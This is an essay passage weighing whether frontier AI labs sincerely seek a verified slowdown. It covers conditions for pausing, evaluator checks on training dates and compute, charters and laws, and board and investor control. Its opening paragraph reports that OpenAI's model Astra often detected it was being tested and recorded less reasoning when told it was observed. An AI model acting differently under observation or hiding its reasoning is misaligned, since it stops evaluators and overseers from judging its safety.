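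OpenAI also needs its own list. Security incidents helped prompt both of its training pauses, so the pauses deserve less than Anthropic's 1.5 unless you think they went further than the incidents required. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in safety testing, OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. That counts against OpenAI, but far from decisively, because a company that releases a doubtful model while its rivals are free to do the same might still hold one back under an agreement.

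### Conduct that would separate the readings

Further speeches will add little evidence, since you would expect them under all four readings. The table shows what you would expect a company to do under each reading in situations where the readings differ more.

| What to watch | Coordination | Reputation | Hype | Moat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditions for slowing | Names the rivals, the activity and the test for restarting | Keeps terms vague, or picks ones nobody will meet | Describes a frightening trigger without a date | Sets terms that small or open developers can't meet |
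| Evaluators confirming training dates and computing use | Agrees, and lets them publish | Agrees, then removes awkward details | Prefers figures that make its models look powerful | Wants every developer to pay for the same checks |
| A charter, contract or law that binds it | Accepts penalties if rivals face them too | Prefers broad principles | Avoids anything that could hold up a launch | Wants a law with high fixed costs |
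| A delay while a rival releases | Keeps a short one; may drop a long one and explain why | Keeps it while people are paying attention | Drops it, or finds something else to launch | Drops it and blames the lack of a law |
| Rules that hurt its own products | Supports them if they cover rivals | Supports them in public, softens them in private | Opposes them | Supports them if rivals lose more |
| Anthropic's decision in January 2027 | Publishes criteria and follows them | Announces either decision with little evidence | Starts training and stresses how powerful the model will be | Uses either decision to argue for its preferred law |

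A company with several motives may match different columns in different rows. Those differences show where an agreement with that company would need the most checking.

#### Exact conditions

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal written for individual researchers, shows what exact conditions could look like. Each signatory promises to leave capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign the same statement. A website would show the running totals but keep the names secret until enough people had joined. Nobody has to go first, because the promises take effect only once every lab has N signatures.

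A lab could copy the design by promising, for example, not to start a pretraining run for 90 days once OpenAI and Google have signed the same text and an evaluator has confirmed that all three have stopped. The terms would be public, and OpenAI and Google would have to accept them, refuse them or suggest others.

A lab can most easily fake such an offer by making it depend on somebody who is certain to refuse. But a long list of necessary partners can also be sincere. One commenter on the researchers' proposal estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. A lab would have less excuse for insisting on all of them before agreeing to a three-week pause.

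#### Training dates and computing use

Outsiders can't tell by looking at a data centre whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the problem that limited the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect those from a distance.

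People inside the company can find out more, as METR has shown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic listed three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. METR also saw enough to say confidently that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the recent speed-up. So an evaluator can confirm dates and computing use, and publish at least some of what it finds. Anthropic could let METR publish the same facts about its next model.

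Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that, because of Anthropic's redactions, the public still had to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal. A company could also mislead its evaluators by calling the start of a large training run a small experiment, splitting the run into pieces, or using rented computers that the evaluators can't see.

Checking total computing power, whatever the company calls the work, would make this harder. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic said it used 6% of its AI research computing power on safety in a sample week in July. One week is weak evidence, because a company can choose a good one. If evaluators confirmed the figure every month, they could show whether moving more than a hundred people to safety work also shifted computing power to it.

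#### Charters, contracts and laws

Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as ones "we hope to formalize over time". He could do that through the company's charter, a contract with penalties or a law. Investors and courts can read a charter, but only the people who signed a contract can see it unless they publish it.

A broad statement of purpose is an obvious way for a company to appear committed without being bound. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, which also warns that the company may not achieve that purpose. The article compares it with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", and notes that the Federal Trade Commission charged Google with deceiving people about privacy seven years after the company went public. A charter that set a maximum rate of progress, or a date before which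 training couldn't start, would give a court a specific commitment to enforce.

Anthropic's largest contracts give it a reason not to slow down. By the Los Angeles Times' count, it has agreed to buy roughly $500 billion of chips and data-centre capacity, and it must pay for much of that even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic would find it much easier to join a verified slowdown if suppliers agreed to postpone deliveries and payments during one. Asking suppliers for that clause would be better evidence that it means its calls for a slowdown than publishing another essay.

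#### Holding back while a rival sells

A rival's launch is public, but only staff and evaluators can see whether a lab that promised to wait is doing so. Zvi points out that the speed-up at Anthropic becomes clear only when you include its unreleased models. A lab could therefore get credit for withholding a model from customers while still using it to build the next one.

A delay under these conditions would still be impressive, because it would get more expensive every week. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company said in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

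Ending the delay would be weaker evidence about the company's sincerity than keeping it, because a leader who has always said that slowing alone is pointless can resume after a rival's launch without breaking any promise. Resuming and then refusing the same terms when the rival offers to slow as well would count against the company.

#### Rules that hurt its own products

The best test would be whether the company supports a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors. For instance, the rule might let an agency delay Anthropic's strongest and most profitable model while a rival's weaker one stayed on sale. Members of Congress can see whether Anthropic's staff argue for such a power or quietly ask for exceptions, but the public usually can't. The public saw the October draft only because somebody leaked it.

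A company can also safely support a rule that has no chance of passing. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's speed limit came without a bill text, a sponsor or a committee. Published bill text would let critics compare what Anthropic asks for with what it says it wants, and a sponsor would make the speed limit a real legislative proposal. Lobbying records would help a little because they show that a company worked on a bill, though not always which side it took on a clause.

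#### January 2027

Anthropic hasn't published the standard it must meet to end its delay, but it has described some of the work. According to Mathur, the company is replacing outside software with its own, improving its training environments and data, and, before it uses major new algorithms in training, checking whether people could still monitor the resulting models. It could say in December which of these jobs it must finish before the delay ends.

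If Anthropic did give criteria, we could learn something from its decision, whether it extended the delay or started the run. Without them, an extension could just as easily be due to late chips, and a start in January could mean only that the six weeks were up. METR's team could confirm when the run began, but Anthropic could still cheat by starting most of the work under another name or, more simply, by declaring the criteria met.

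The date may also deserve less attention than it will get. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks his model underestimates the effect a little. He estimates that the 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, he estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

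So anyone checking on Anthropic in January should also ask whether it is still observing the wait. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't promise a log of which jobs used each new model. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic has separately limited its own use of one model while testing continued, so there is a precedent for restricting internal use.

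### When the leader means it but the company doesn't follow

The 58% in the example is an estimate about a company, but most of the promises come from one person. Suppose you are 95% sure that a chief executive is sincere. You think a sincere leader would get the company to slow 60% of the time, and that a board or a law would make the company slow 20% of the time even if the leader was bluffing. The chance that the company slows is then

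0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 58%.

Someone can be almost certain that Amodei means what he says and still think it only slightly more likely than not that Anthropic would do it. These numbers are invented too, but in this example learning more about his character would remove little of the doubt, because most of it comes from the 60%, which depends on who can overrule him.

#### The board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it elects and removes a majority of the board. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members at the time of the October filing were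 Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

Amodei doesn't control the shareholder vote alone either. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so with all seven voting, he needs three others to agree.

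On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This could help or hurt a slowdown. The founders might protect Amodei from directors who wanted to race, or they might defeat trustees who thought the company had stopped being careful. The Los Angeles Times calls the second case one of the murkier parts of the arrangement, since nobody knows how such a dispute would end.

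#### Shareholders and the people who pay the bills

Public investors can't use their votes to make Anthropic race, because their shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the prospectus warns them the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. This voting structure protects a leader who wants to slow down, but it also prevents investors worried about safety from outvoting one who doesn't. As a warning, The Straits Times cites Meta, which resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety for years and agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

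Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a lab even if they have no vote. Even by Yeni Şafak's lower count of $417 billion, Anthropic's computing commitments equal nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. If sales stalled for a year, Anthropic would still have to pay its bills, and a fall in the share price would make the company less attractive to staff who are partly paid in shares. A slowdown that covered every major lab would be easier to afford, since customers would have no newer model to switch to.

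Altman's quick return to OpenAI in 2023 shows how powerful this sort of pressure can be. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that the directors who fired him had no duty to increase profits, under a structure he had helped design, but still gave way to Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable shares. Those groups defended Altman then, but they could turn on him if he held back a profitable model for a year.

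Anthropic's general counsel told nervous investors at the time that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to Time. The two companies do have different legal structures, but no class of shares can stop engineers from leaving or customers from buying a rival's model.

#### A parent company

Even if Hassabis believes everything in his July essay, Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and can still decide how much computing power it gets and when Google sells the result, just as Google made its own decision on military uses. A statement from Alphabet's board or its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google would slow down on specific terms would therefore be much better evidence than another endorsement from Hassabis.

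At xAI the gap between the leader and the company is much smaller. The Straits Times points out that SpaceX, which now owns the lab, concentrated power in Musk when it went public, whereas Anthropic spread control among its founders. Few people could stop Musk from slowing down, or from changing his mind a month later. Rivals would therefore have more reason to ask him to put down a deposit or accept a legal penalty than to publish another post saying he agrees.
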